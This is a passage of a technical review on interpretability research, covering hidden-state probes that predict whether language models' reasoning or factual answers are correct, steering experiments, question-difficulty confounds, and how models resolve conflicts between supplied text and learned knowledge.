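A small controlled experiment gives better evidence that a readable signal can be useless for steering. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle. To make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, the model might try 6 × 75 = 450, write "BACK" to abandon that line, and then compute 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. A program can check after each step whether the target is still reachable without going back, so the researchers had an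 exact label for every step.

From early in the solution, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model along the probes' directions and along the differences between average states. They also optimised a direction to make a correct final answer more likely. None consistently improved the model's reasoning. The optimised direction is the most informative test, because its failure can't be explained by a probe having picked up the wrong feature. But the result covers one puzzle and one tiny model, and adding a single direction is a crude way to change a computation.

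A more selective method did raise accuracy. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, worked with attention heads, the parallel units that make up a model's attention step. For each head they compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem and found the few directions along which the head's outputs differed most. While the model writes, the method measures how far a head has moved along those directions:

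d = ‖B(a − μ)‖²

where a is the head's current output, μ is its average output in correct solutions, and the rows of B are the error directions. If d exceeds a threshold set from correct solutions, the method pulls the output back:

a_new = a − αBᵀB(a − μ)

The method steers the model only in some cases and otherwise does nothing. On 500 MATH problems, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 47.8% to 53.0%, while two methods that always steer reached 49.8% and 50.6%. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.4% on a set of programming problems, but it rose only from 86.0% to 86.7% on school mathematics.

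These gains are evidence against the general claim that activity associated with errors has no influence on reasoning. The method may have worked better than Yuan's because its directions come from comparisons within a problem, which largely cancels out difficulty, but the two methods also differ in where and when they act. The gains are modest, though. On MATH, the number of wrong answers fell by about a tenth.

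Another option is to steer what the model does next. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers reasoning strategies rather than the error direction. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features. On average, the method corrected 7 percentage points more errors than making the model reason for longer. Steering has also corrected some actions of web agents.

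### Stopping, abstaining and choosing

A system can also use the signal without changing the model's computation. Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and continue. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of six such models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, at words like these. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each passage to predict whether the answer in it was correct. The probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on one set of competition problems. Probes transferred well between two mathematics datasets but poorly from mathematics to logic puzzles, where their AUROC was 0.56 to 0.63.

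Zhang and colleagues also report that the probe could predict an answer's correctness before the model had written it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a passage and 79% accurate at its best. But about 77% of the model's answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC, which also rose towards the end of the passage, is better evidence of a signal.

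They then stopped the same model as soon as the probe's score for an answer passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. A stricter threshold cut tokens by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every problem after the same number of answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar output length.

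Using the probe therefore reduces the computation needed for reasoning without increasing the number of problems solved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode correctness but fail to use this information. The model does often continue after an answer that the probe rates as safe, but the probe could achieve much of the reduction by recognising easy problems, without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

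The gain was smaller for deciding when to withhold an answer. Kirin used a probe on the reasoning up to the final-answer line and kept the 70% of answers with the highest probe scores. Of these, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% when answers were selected using only surface features such as length and token probabilities. The reasoning had often stated the conclusion before that line, so this probe checks answers more than it forecasts them. The probe on the first 48 tokens added no measurable benefit once four finished solutions could be compared.

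Larger probes with more detailed training data do better at choosing. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) generated about 32,000 solutions and had a language model mark every step as right or wrong. They trained a probe, a network with under 10 million parameters, on the hidden states from all layers. For Qwen3-8B, the probe detected wrong steps in mathematics about as well as the best process reward models, which are separate language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained to judge steps from the text. It did better than these models on planning tasks and general-knowledge questions.

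When this probe chose among ten solutions to each science question, accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 92.5% for choosing the most frequent answer. On school mathematics, choosing the most frequent answer was better (97.6% against 96.1%). Ni and colleagues also used the probe during the reasoning. At each step, the system sampled five continuations of each of five partial solutions and kept the five that the probe rated highest. This search raised accuracy on a calendar-planning task from 23.5% for a single attempt to 48.0%, but lowered it on MATH from 92.4% to 86.8%. With the same kind of search, a reward model that reads only text reached 45.0% on the calendar task, so most of the gain there probably comes from the search rather than the hidden states.

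### Finding the faulty step

To repair a solution without generating many alternatives, a system would have to locate the error. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, look for the first wrong step by scoring the steps of a solution by the geometry of their hidden states. Their first detector needs correctness labels even when it is in use, so it serves only to estimate how much signal the hidden states contain. A second detector learns to reproduce the first one's scores from hidden states alone.

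A wrong step does not always ruin a solution, however, because the model may notice the mistake and recover. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, therefore looked for the point of no return. They took wrong solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had the model continue from many points in each, and estimated the chance V_t that a continuation from step t ends correctly. The best chance still ahead at step t is

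V*_t = max V_s, over all s ≥ t

and the faulty step is the first one at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. Suppose a solution sets up the right approach, makes a sign error and then develops the wrong result. Continuations often succeed from before the sign error and almost never from after it, so the sign error is the faulty step. Some wrong solutions have no such step, either because the problem was out of reach from the start (a capability gap) or because the model could still have recovered at the end (a near miss).

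In a 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on hidden states to find the faulty step in a solution came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases. A rule that ignored the hidden states and always guessed the same fraction of the way through the solution did so in 46.9%, because the faulty step usually comes late. The probe did not beat this rule in any of ten training runs. An average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setting but not clearly under another, so the hidden states may contain a little information about where the faulty step is.

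The same study trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was correct. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 for a classifier using eleven features of the text. But the probe rated 81% of the solutions made wrong by a single faulty step as more likely correct than not, compared with 47% of the near misses. This pattern may not be inherent in the hidden states, since another probe, trained differently, gave solutions with a faulty step lower scores than near misses.

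Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels explain much of the failure to find the step, since each label depends on only 4 to 16 continuations per point. For about half of the solutions, they also used the state from an earlier step as the state for the final one. A better probe might therefore still succeed. Searching with the continuations came within two steps of the correct one in 80% of cases, but the same continuations had defined the correct step, and generating them takes far more computation than running a probe.

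## How much of the signal comes from the question and not from the model?

Much of the signal comes from the question. A probe can score well by learning which questions are hard, or which people and places are well known, without detecting anything about the model's particular answer. Researchers have tried to separate the two sources by comparing probes with predictors that have no access to the model. A model's hidden states seem to hold a little extra information about whether it will answer factual questions correctly, but researchers have found none for mathematics problems using the same test. How much a probe can detect also depends on why the answer is wrong.

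### Predicting errors from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several ways a question can reveal whether a model is likely to answer correctly. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can predict many of its errors just by recognising history questions. Guessing has a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question but almost none on an open question. Some answer keys are also incomplete. If the key lists Daniel Bernoulli's field only as physics, "mathematics" counts as an error, and a probe can learn that questions of this type tend to produce errors.

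To estimate the combined effect, Seo and colleagues gave each question to a text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers summarising its content. This model has only 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts. A classifier trained on its output predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Its highest score was on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, where a probe on Llama's hidden states reached 0.89. The researchers then split ParaRel so that the test questions covered subjects absent from the training data. The text classifier's AUROC fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70.

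The probe lost much of its score, but its lead over the text classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues attribute this lead to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. That is probably too generous, because the classifier's small embedding model is likely to be poor at telling famous people from obscure ones, and fame also predicts whether an answer is right. When the researchers told Llama to answer in one word in this test, the probabilities for the first token of its answer predicted errors slightly better (0.73) than the probe did from hidden states.

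The lead of probes over question-only baselines also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared the two on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. Hidden states added 25 percentage points of accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 4 for Qwen3 1.7B and 6 for Qwen3 4B, so size does not explain the difference. The paper points to Llama's training, in which developers taught the model to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. If that is the reason, training can strengthen the signal. The baselines relied on word counts and simple features of the text, so they would also miss much of the effect of popularity. They had this weakness for every model, so the contrast between models is more reliable than the 25-point figure.

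### Using another model's hidden states as a control

A fairer comparison gives the question to another model of similar size. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used this approach to test for privileged knowledge, the part of the signal that only a model's own hidden states would hold. To predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and another on Gemma 2 9B's hidden states for the same question. Gemma's states reflect the question and what Gemma knows, but nothing that happened inside Llama. The measure is

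gap = AUROC(own hidden states) − AUROC(best other model's hidden states)

They computed it for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). All the probes used the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The main scores are averages over layers.

On the full test sets, probes on a model's own hidden states predicted its results little or no better than probes on other models' hidden states. In mathematics, the two did equally well. On factual questions, only Gemma's own hidden states had a clear advantage, but they were usually also the best for predicting other models' results. Gemma's advantage may therefore only mean that it represents questions better in general.

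The models could still have privileged knowledge of their own success that this comparison would barely show, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. If Gemma's hidden states revealed perfectly whether Gemma would be right, and nothing else, a probe on them would still predict Llama's result correctly for about 80% of the factual questions.

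Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. For TriviaQA, this left about 1,600 to 2,300 of the 10,000 questions, depending on the pair of models. They still trained the probes on all the questions. A probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to detect when Gemma would be right and predict the opposite for Llama.

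On these disagreements, all three models had a gap on all three factual datasets. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5%, but this does not mean 0.05 of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that a model's own hidden states cover:

share = (AUROC_own − AUROC_other) / (1 − AUROC_other)

A second version of the analysis added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison. In that version, Gemma's gap on TriviaQA was 0.034 and the share was 6.8%, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best other model and 0.53 for Gemma's own states. The same calculation for all three models and all three factual datasets gives AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 for a model's own states. The gap is statistically reliable in most cases, but a probe with these scores would be nearly useless for catching errors on such questions.

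The test may also put the other model's probe at a disadvantage, which could explain part of the gap. When the models disagree, any signal of Gemma's own success in its states predicts the wrong outcome for Llama. The probe still relies on that signal because the two models usually succeeded together in the training data. But this effect only arises if Gemma's states hold information specific to Gemma's success, which would itself be privileged knowledge.

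In mathematics, a model's own states had no advantage over another model's, even on problems where the models disagreed. On MATH, the three models' own states did slightly worse than the best other model's, by 0.004 to 0.011. On GSM1K, other models' states did better at most layers, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. One model's states seem to reflect a problem's difficulty about as well as another's. However, the probes only used states from the end of the question, so the test cannot rule out a model-specific signal that appears during the reasoning, which is where Kirin found that hidden states could separate two answers to the same question.

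Two further results suggest that the factual signal depends on recall. The gap was near zero in early layers, became positive around layers 10 to 15 and grew from there, as one would expect if it came from facts the model retrieves along the way. Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, introduced by "This text discusses". On TriviaQA, probes on these lists kept 75% of their advantage over guessing, which means that much of the ordinary probe score comes from how familiar the things in the question are. On GSM1K they did no better than guessing, since a list containing "savings account" gives little indication of how hard the calculation is.

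### Right and wrong answers to the same questions

Researchers can also remove the effect of question difficulty by using questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. Before doing this, Servedio and colleagues repeated Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 experiment, in which many false statements came from random substitutions, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". The probe was 83% accurate at the best layer of Llama 2 7B. They then replaced the random values with false ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true values. The original probe's accuracy fell to 74%, and a probe trained on the new statements reached 77%. For OPT 6.7B, an older model, accuracy fell from 71% to about 65%.

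In the last stage, the models wrote the statements themselves. Each model answered every TriviaQA question ten times, and Servedio and colleagues kept only the questions it got right about half the time, so that question difficulty would help the probe little. Average probe accuracy was only 56% to 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing, and adjusting the threshold did not improve it.

The drop is good evidence that earlier scores depended on easy examples, but it does not show that the signal vanishes once difficulty is controlled for. The probes used the last token, and Orgad and colleagues had found a stronger signal at the exact answer. Using a single threshold for all questions is also a demanding test, which the probe in the Volvo B58 example would have failed even though it ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. So hidden states can help to choose between answers to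 the same question, even if they are not a reliable sign of whether a single answer is true.

### False answers that resemble recall

If the signal mostly reflects whether a model is recalling something, a probe should catch invented answers and miss errors that come from real associations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 12,293 factual prompts.

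Given the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that has learned nothing about this person may write "Portland", which has no connection with the name. The paper calls this an unassociated hallucination. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may write "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", which the paper calls an associated hallucination. Obama lived and worked in Chicago for years, so the two names often occur together. The same association would give a true answer if the prompt asked where Obama taught law.

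To sort actual errors into these groups, Cheang and colleagues stopped attention from carrying information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The change should be large for "Chicago", which depends on Obama's name, and small for "Portland". They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

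A probe on Llama's hidden state at the last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The drop was larger when the answer's probability was used instead, from 0.86 to 0.49, and when the subject's popularity on Wikipedia was used, from 0.87 to 0.48. For Mistral, the probe's AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.63.

The sorting method creates some of this difference, because an error counts as unassociated when it depends less on the subject than a typical correct answer does. A probe may detect that weaker dependence. But Cheang and colleagues found the same pattern when they disturbed the hidden states of the subject or of the last token without changing attention. The 0.69 also suggests that hidden states contain information about associated errors that popularity does not capture. Some of that information may still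 come from the question, since a prompt about someone's father may be harder than one about a birthplace.

Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. For the least popular subjects, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated, the kind that probes tend to miss.

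Cheang and colleagues also tried to train Llama to refuse when it would otherwise be wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new prompts of that kind. It also refused 28% of the prompts that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors worked poorly even for associated errors, of which Llama refused 33%.

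### Errors that a model repeats every time

Sampling several answers cannot expose an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing. For example, a model may always name aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, as some web pages do, although magnesium is lighter. Or it may always answer "new moon" instead of "full moon" when asked which phase occurs when the Earth is between the moon and the sun.

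Tan and colleagues tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and a set of science questions. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions. The last column gives the range of drops across all four models and both datasets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors | Range of drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.15–0.23 |
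| Asking the model if the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.33–0.47 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Same probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.04–0.10 |

Agreement between samples can't detect these errors, because they are defined as errors on which every sample agrees. Its score can fall below 0.5 because samples disagree on some questions the model answers correctly. Probes hold up best, but these comparisons pool different questions, so part of the probes' remaining score may come from recognising kinds of question.

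Self-consistent errors may also become more important as models improve. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer on the science questions, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The Llama series showed a similar pattern.

The second model in the table's last row receives the question and the first model's answer. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on its hidden states and combined the two scores:

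score = (1 − λ)·s_first + λ·s_second

where λ sets the weight of the second model. This helps because models often make different mistakes. Other models repeated only 5% to 14% of Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on TriviaQA, and 13% to 29% on the science questions. If the second model has learned that magnesium is the lightest structural metal, "aluminium" conflicts with its knowledge even though it fits the first model's.

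The gain comes from using the second model to check facts, not from anything hidden in the first model, and the gain is larger when the second model stores more facts. On TriviaQA, adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors by less than 0.01, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it from 0.87 to 0.95. When the evidence is in the text, an outside model can be enough on its own. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 for probes on a separate observer model. Its test set, RAGTruth, contains answers and summaries that should follow from a supplied source, so the observer can compare each one with its source.

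A second model helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models agreed more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% compared with 90.5%). These rates are higher than Tan's partly because they include only questions that all the compared models got wrong, and because multiple choice offers few wrong answers. They still suggest that a second model may help less when the models are strong.

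### Missing knowledge and false knowledge

Probes of hidden states seem to be much better at detecting missing knowledge than learned falsehoods. If a model has learned little about a subject, little information about it reaches the end of the prompt, and a probe can detect this. But a model can recall a learned falsehood through the same steps as a learned fact, which leaves little for a probe to detect. A single score for all errors hides this difference, so Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately.

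Errors about facts that have changed since training are probably hard to detect. If a company has replaced its chief executive, or a program has renamed an option, the model will retrieve the old answer through the same association it used when that answer was correct. These studies did not test outdated facts separately, but their results suggest that a probe would often fail to flag such an answer. The model's internal state would then indicate an error only if something in the input contradicted what the model had learned.

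## What happens inside a model when a text contradicts what it has learned?

When a passage contradicts something a model has learned, a probe on the middle layers can usually detect the conflict, and slightly later layers carry information about whether the model will follow the passage or what it learned. Experiments have also uncovered parts of the process by which the two compete. But the signal the probe detects does not indicate which of them is wrong, and some of it may come from oddities in the test passages.

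### Building a conflict

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Yu and colleagues used prompts of this form in 2023, and Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated their experiments on 31 models. Researchers first have to find out what the model answers without the false sentence. If it answers "Warsaw", adding the sentence creates a knowledge conflict, and they can measure whether the model now writes "Warsaw" from memory or "London" from the context. If the model never learned the answer, writing "London" reveals nothing about how it handles conflicts. Several of the smaller models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested could not name the author of any book in the test unaided, so they had no memory for a false author to contradict. (A question such as "Why is London the capital of Poland?" contains a false premise,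 which the next section covers.)

A model may give a right answer by guessing, so Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, count an answer as the model's belief only if the model gives it for several wordings of the question and rejects the alternative. This test establishes what the model believes, whether or not the belief is true.

The form of the contradicting passage also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier studies that seem to disagree. In one, which swapped names in existing passages, models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent passages written to support the false answer, models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how coherent the passages were. For example, a passage about Warsaw with the name changed to London may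 still mention the Vistula, the river that runs through Warsaw.

### Detecting the conflict

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B each question with a passage that either supported or contradicted its learned answer. For the Poland question, the supporting passage would name Warsaw and the contradicting one London. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token before the answer to distinguish the two cases.

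In the early layers, the probes did no better than guessing. They began to detect the conflict around layer 8, and their accuracy peaked at about 90% at layer 14 of 32, then declined slightly. After layer 14, probes on what each layer adds to the residual stream did much worse than probes on the stream itself, so later layers probably add little new information about the conflict.

Because the main results use real passages with swapped names, the probe might only detect that a name does not fit the rest of its passage, or that it was an improbable word at that point (a later section covers this kind of surprise). Neither requires the model to compare the passage with its own answer to the question. One could test this by making the same swaps in passages about facts the model doesn't know. A probe that detects conflicts with memory should not respond to those swaps.

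Zhao and colleagues then looked only at contradicting passages and compared the cases where the model followed the passage with those where it answered from memory. Between layers 20 and 30, the hidden state was more skewed when the model followed the passage, meaning that a few of its entries accounted for more of its total size. One of their three measures was the Hoyer index:

S(h) = (√d − Σ|hᵢ| / √(Σhᵢ²)) / (√d − 1)

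where d is the number of entries. The index is 0 when all entries have the same size, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), and 1 when only one entry is not zero, as in (2, 0, 0, 0).

A probe can also predict which source the model will use, and its performance improved up to layer 16. Because this is two layers after the conflict signal peaked, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects the conflict before choosing a source. The order of the peaks is weak evidence for this, since one of the two distinctions may be harder for a linear probe to read. The probe that predicts the source may also rely on how familiar the subject is, because models tend to answer from what they learned in training, rather than from the text, when a fact is well known.

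Probes can also detect disagreements between two supplied passages. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, report AUROCs above 0.85 for most of six types of conflict in Llama 3.1 8B, with similar patterns in a 20-billion-parameter model. The models still relied too heavily on whichever passage came first. The researchers steered Llama towards the average of its hidden states after reading each passage alone, which raised its accuracy on conflicts about dates from 19.5% to 38.7%. This intervention targets the preference for the first passage, not the conflict signal that the probes detect, so it doesn't show that the model uses that signal.

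Conflicts are harder to detect in long outputs because few tokens contain one. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trains a probe to classify every token of a model's reasoning, and gives extra weight to the tokens with a conflict so that the probe doesn't learn to label every token "no conflict".

A probe's classification of a claim as true or false can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed conversations to a Gemma model, including one about the model's own consciousness. The probe's results for generic facts stayed roughly the same, but its results for claims related to the conversation could change dramatically. A detector that compares new text with the model's decoded beliefs might therefore stop flagging a false claim once the model has been responding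 as if it were true for long enough.

### Competing attention heads

Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed that some attention heads promote the answer in the context and others the answer in memory. In the Poland prompt, a context head would copy "London" to the position where the answer begins, and a memory head would bring "Warsaw" there, using what earlier layers retrieved about Poland. Since the residual stream is a sum, we can approximate London's advantage by adding up what each component contributes to it:

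score(London) − score(Warsaw) ≈ Σ cⱼ

Here cⱼ is positive for a component that favours the context and negative for one that favours memory. If the context heads add up to 5 and the memory heads to −3, London scores 2 higher than Warsaw. Switching off a context head that contributes 3 would make Warsaw score 1 higher than London.

This works as a method of control only if a head's contribution stays much the same from prompt to prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that it does not. They switched off individual heads in Gemma 2B while it answered questions about capitals. Each prompt contained either a single false sentence, as in the Poland prompt, or a coherent paragraph arguing for the false answer.

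With the single sentence, switching off any one of the four most influential heads made the context's answer more likely, by 0.11 to 0.18. With the paragraph, switching off two of the same heads made the context's answer less likely, by 0.13 and 0.17, and the memorised answer more likely. These two heads had therefore promoted the memorised answer with the sentence and the context's answer with the paragraph. The other two kept the same role, though their effects were smaller.

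Combining interventions also gave uneven results. With a coherent paragraph, the model gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off three raised it to 0.24, but with ten it fell back to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which then behave differently. Their method runs the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few heads that had consistent effects, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. This usually controlled the model's choice of source better than earlier methods did.

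Fouilhé and colleagues describe this result as heads switching roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The change may be more than slight, because a paragraph of about 120 tokens replaces a single sentence. But they also found that small changes to a prompt can greatly affect behaviour. Beginning the answer with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of using the question format can change how often a model answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 80). In one 2.8-billion-parameter model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of answers based on the context from 29% to 93%. In some other models, the same paragraph lowered it. A mechanism identified with one prompt may therefore not explain the model's behaviour with another.

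Steering can change the source of a model's answer without targeting particular heads. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, computed a direction as the difference between the average hidden states for sentences that give a false answer to the question and for sentences that mention the same word in an unrelated way. Adding this direction at the false answer's tokens ("London", in our example) raised the share of correct answers in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from near zero to 66%, but it required a strength of 30 and made the text markedly less fluent. Steering the model towards copying required a strength of only 3 and worked at several places in the prompt.

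*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) also found a single direction that controls whether a model relies on context or memory. The instructions to use one or the other produced distinct values along this direction only in models that were good at following them. The direction therefore seems to represent which source the model will use, rather than whether the sources disagree.

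### Text and images

The competition also depends on how quickly the model recognises what the question is about. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested this in seven models that accept images, using people, buildings and artworks instead of countries. For example, the context might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and the question would then either name the tower or show a picture of it. The researchers kept only cases in which the model could recognise the subject and recall the correct fact when there was no conflict.

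When Gemma 3 12B was asked which country a building was in, it answered from memory 2% of the time if the question named the building and 83% of the time if the question showed a picture of it instead. When asked for the artist of a work, it answered from memory 6% and 37% of the time, respectively. There was no gap for birth years. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, any gaps were small or slightly reversed. Size alone does not explain this, since a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model still had a 20-percentage-point gap for buildings.

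To find the cause, the researchers measured how strongly each model favoured the memorised answer:

M = log P(memorised answer) − log P(answer in the context)

They first switched off the MLPs (the small networks that follow the attention step) in five consecutive layers, at the tokens of the name or picture. These networks help retrieve facts about a subject. M fell considerably for pictures but changed much less for names.

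Either retrieval is always weaker for names, or reading the context suppresses it. To test which, the researchers stopped the name's tokens from attending to the context. M rose sharply, so the model now favoured its memory. When they also held the MLP outputs at their values from the normal run, most of the rise disappeared. Attention to the context must therefore have been reducing what the MLPs retrieved in the normal run. Blocking attention made little difference for pictures.

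Paraselli and colleagues suspected that a picture takes many layers to become recognisable as, say, the Eiffel Tower, and that by then the MLPs have already retrieved the fact. They tested this with back-patching, a form of activation patching that moves states from a later layer to an earlier one. They took the picture's hidden states from the second half of the network in a run without the false sentence and inserted them into the first layer of a run with it. The share of answers from memory fell to near the level for names. Asking the models to reason in writing did not reliably help, and gaps of 16 to 31 percentage points remained in the three models tested.

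The evidence that context suppresses recall is fairly strong, because several different interventions support it. Jeripity Venkata also claims that attention detects the conflict, which is harder to establish because reading any text might suppress recall, whether or not it contradicts anything. In a study the paper cites, by Cheng and colleagues (2024), models disregarded their learned answer in over 60% of cases when given a passage, even an irrelevant one.

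### Conflicts between two learned facts

A contradiction can also lie within the training data, rather than between the prompt and what the model has learned. For example, the data may state both that Warsaw is Poland's capital and that London is. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts by training four models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of fictional people. A thousand of these people had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as their university. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model without the contradictory versions.

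They then converted the hidden state at each layer into next-token probabilities, a technique called the logit lens. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the probabilities for both copies became steadily more concentrated until about layer 40. After that, the probabilities for the copy without contradictions continued to converge on a single answer, while those for the other copy became more spread out as a competing answer gained probability. The other three models behaved similarly.

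This is much later than the middle-layer signal that Zhao and colleagues found, but the methods differ. The logit lens detects a conflict only once it affects the probabilities of possible answers, whereas a probe could detect it earlier in another form.

Pham and colleagues also replaced the output of one attention layer with the output from the copy without contradictions. At the best layer, this switched the answer in 21% to 67% of the fictional cases, depending on the model, but in only 14% to 43% of cases about real people and events. They then looked for attention heads that were important in at least half of all conflicts, because such heads might form a general mechanism for handling conflicts. Patching these heads switched at most 29% of the answers about real subjects. This does not rule out a general mechanism, but it fits better with separate processes that each retrieve one fact,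 where the more strongly activated process determines the answer. If so, a model could contain two incompatible facts without any internal state that marks them as incompatible.

### Telling correct passages from incorrect ones

A more useful signal would indicate whether a supplied passage is correct. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, looked for one using trivia questions with either the original passage or a version in which a language model had replaced the correct answer. They scored each passage by

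score = C − λK

where C measures how closely the hidden states of the answer resemble the parts of the passage the model attended to most, and K measures how much the MLPs change the model's predictions, which they treat as a sign of recall. The constant λ puts the two on the same scale.

Averaged over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the correct passage scored higher than the incorrect one in 79.2% of pairs. The models' stated confidence was higher with the correct passage in only about 20% of pairs, but ties count as failures, so this does not mean that the models were usually more confident with the incorrect passage. Incorrect passages still often misled the models. Llama 3 8B answered 71% of the questions correctly with no passage, 89% with the correct one and 36% with the incorrect one.

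The score may mostly measure whether a passage agrees with what the model has learned, rather than whether the passage is correct. Llama could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the incorrect passage was usually also the one that contradicted what it had learned. A score that measured only agreement could rank those pairs correctly, but it would fail when a passage corrected one of the model's errors. Calculating the score only for questions that the model gets wrong without a passage could separate agreement from correctness.

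### Why a conflict doesn't show which side is wrong

Fouilhé and colleagues give an example in which the model's memory is out of date. Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022 and lost the 2026 final to Spain. If a model trained before that final reads that Spain are the champions, the text contradicts its memory just as "The capital of Poland is London" does, but here the text is right. Sun and colleagues use questions with two or more acceptable answers, so a passage can contradict a model's belief without either being wrong.

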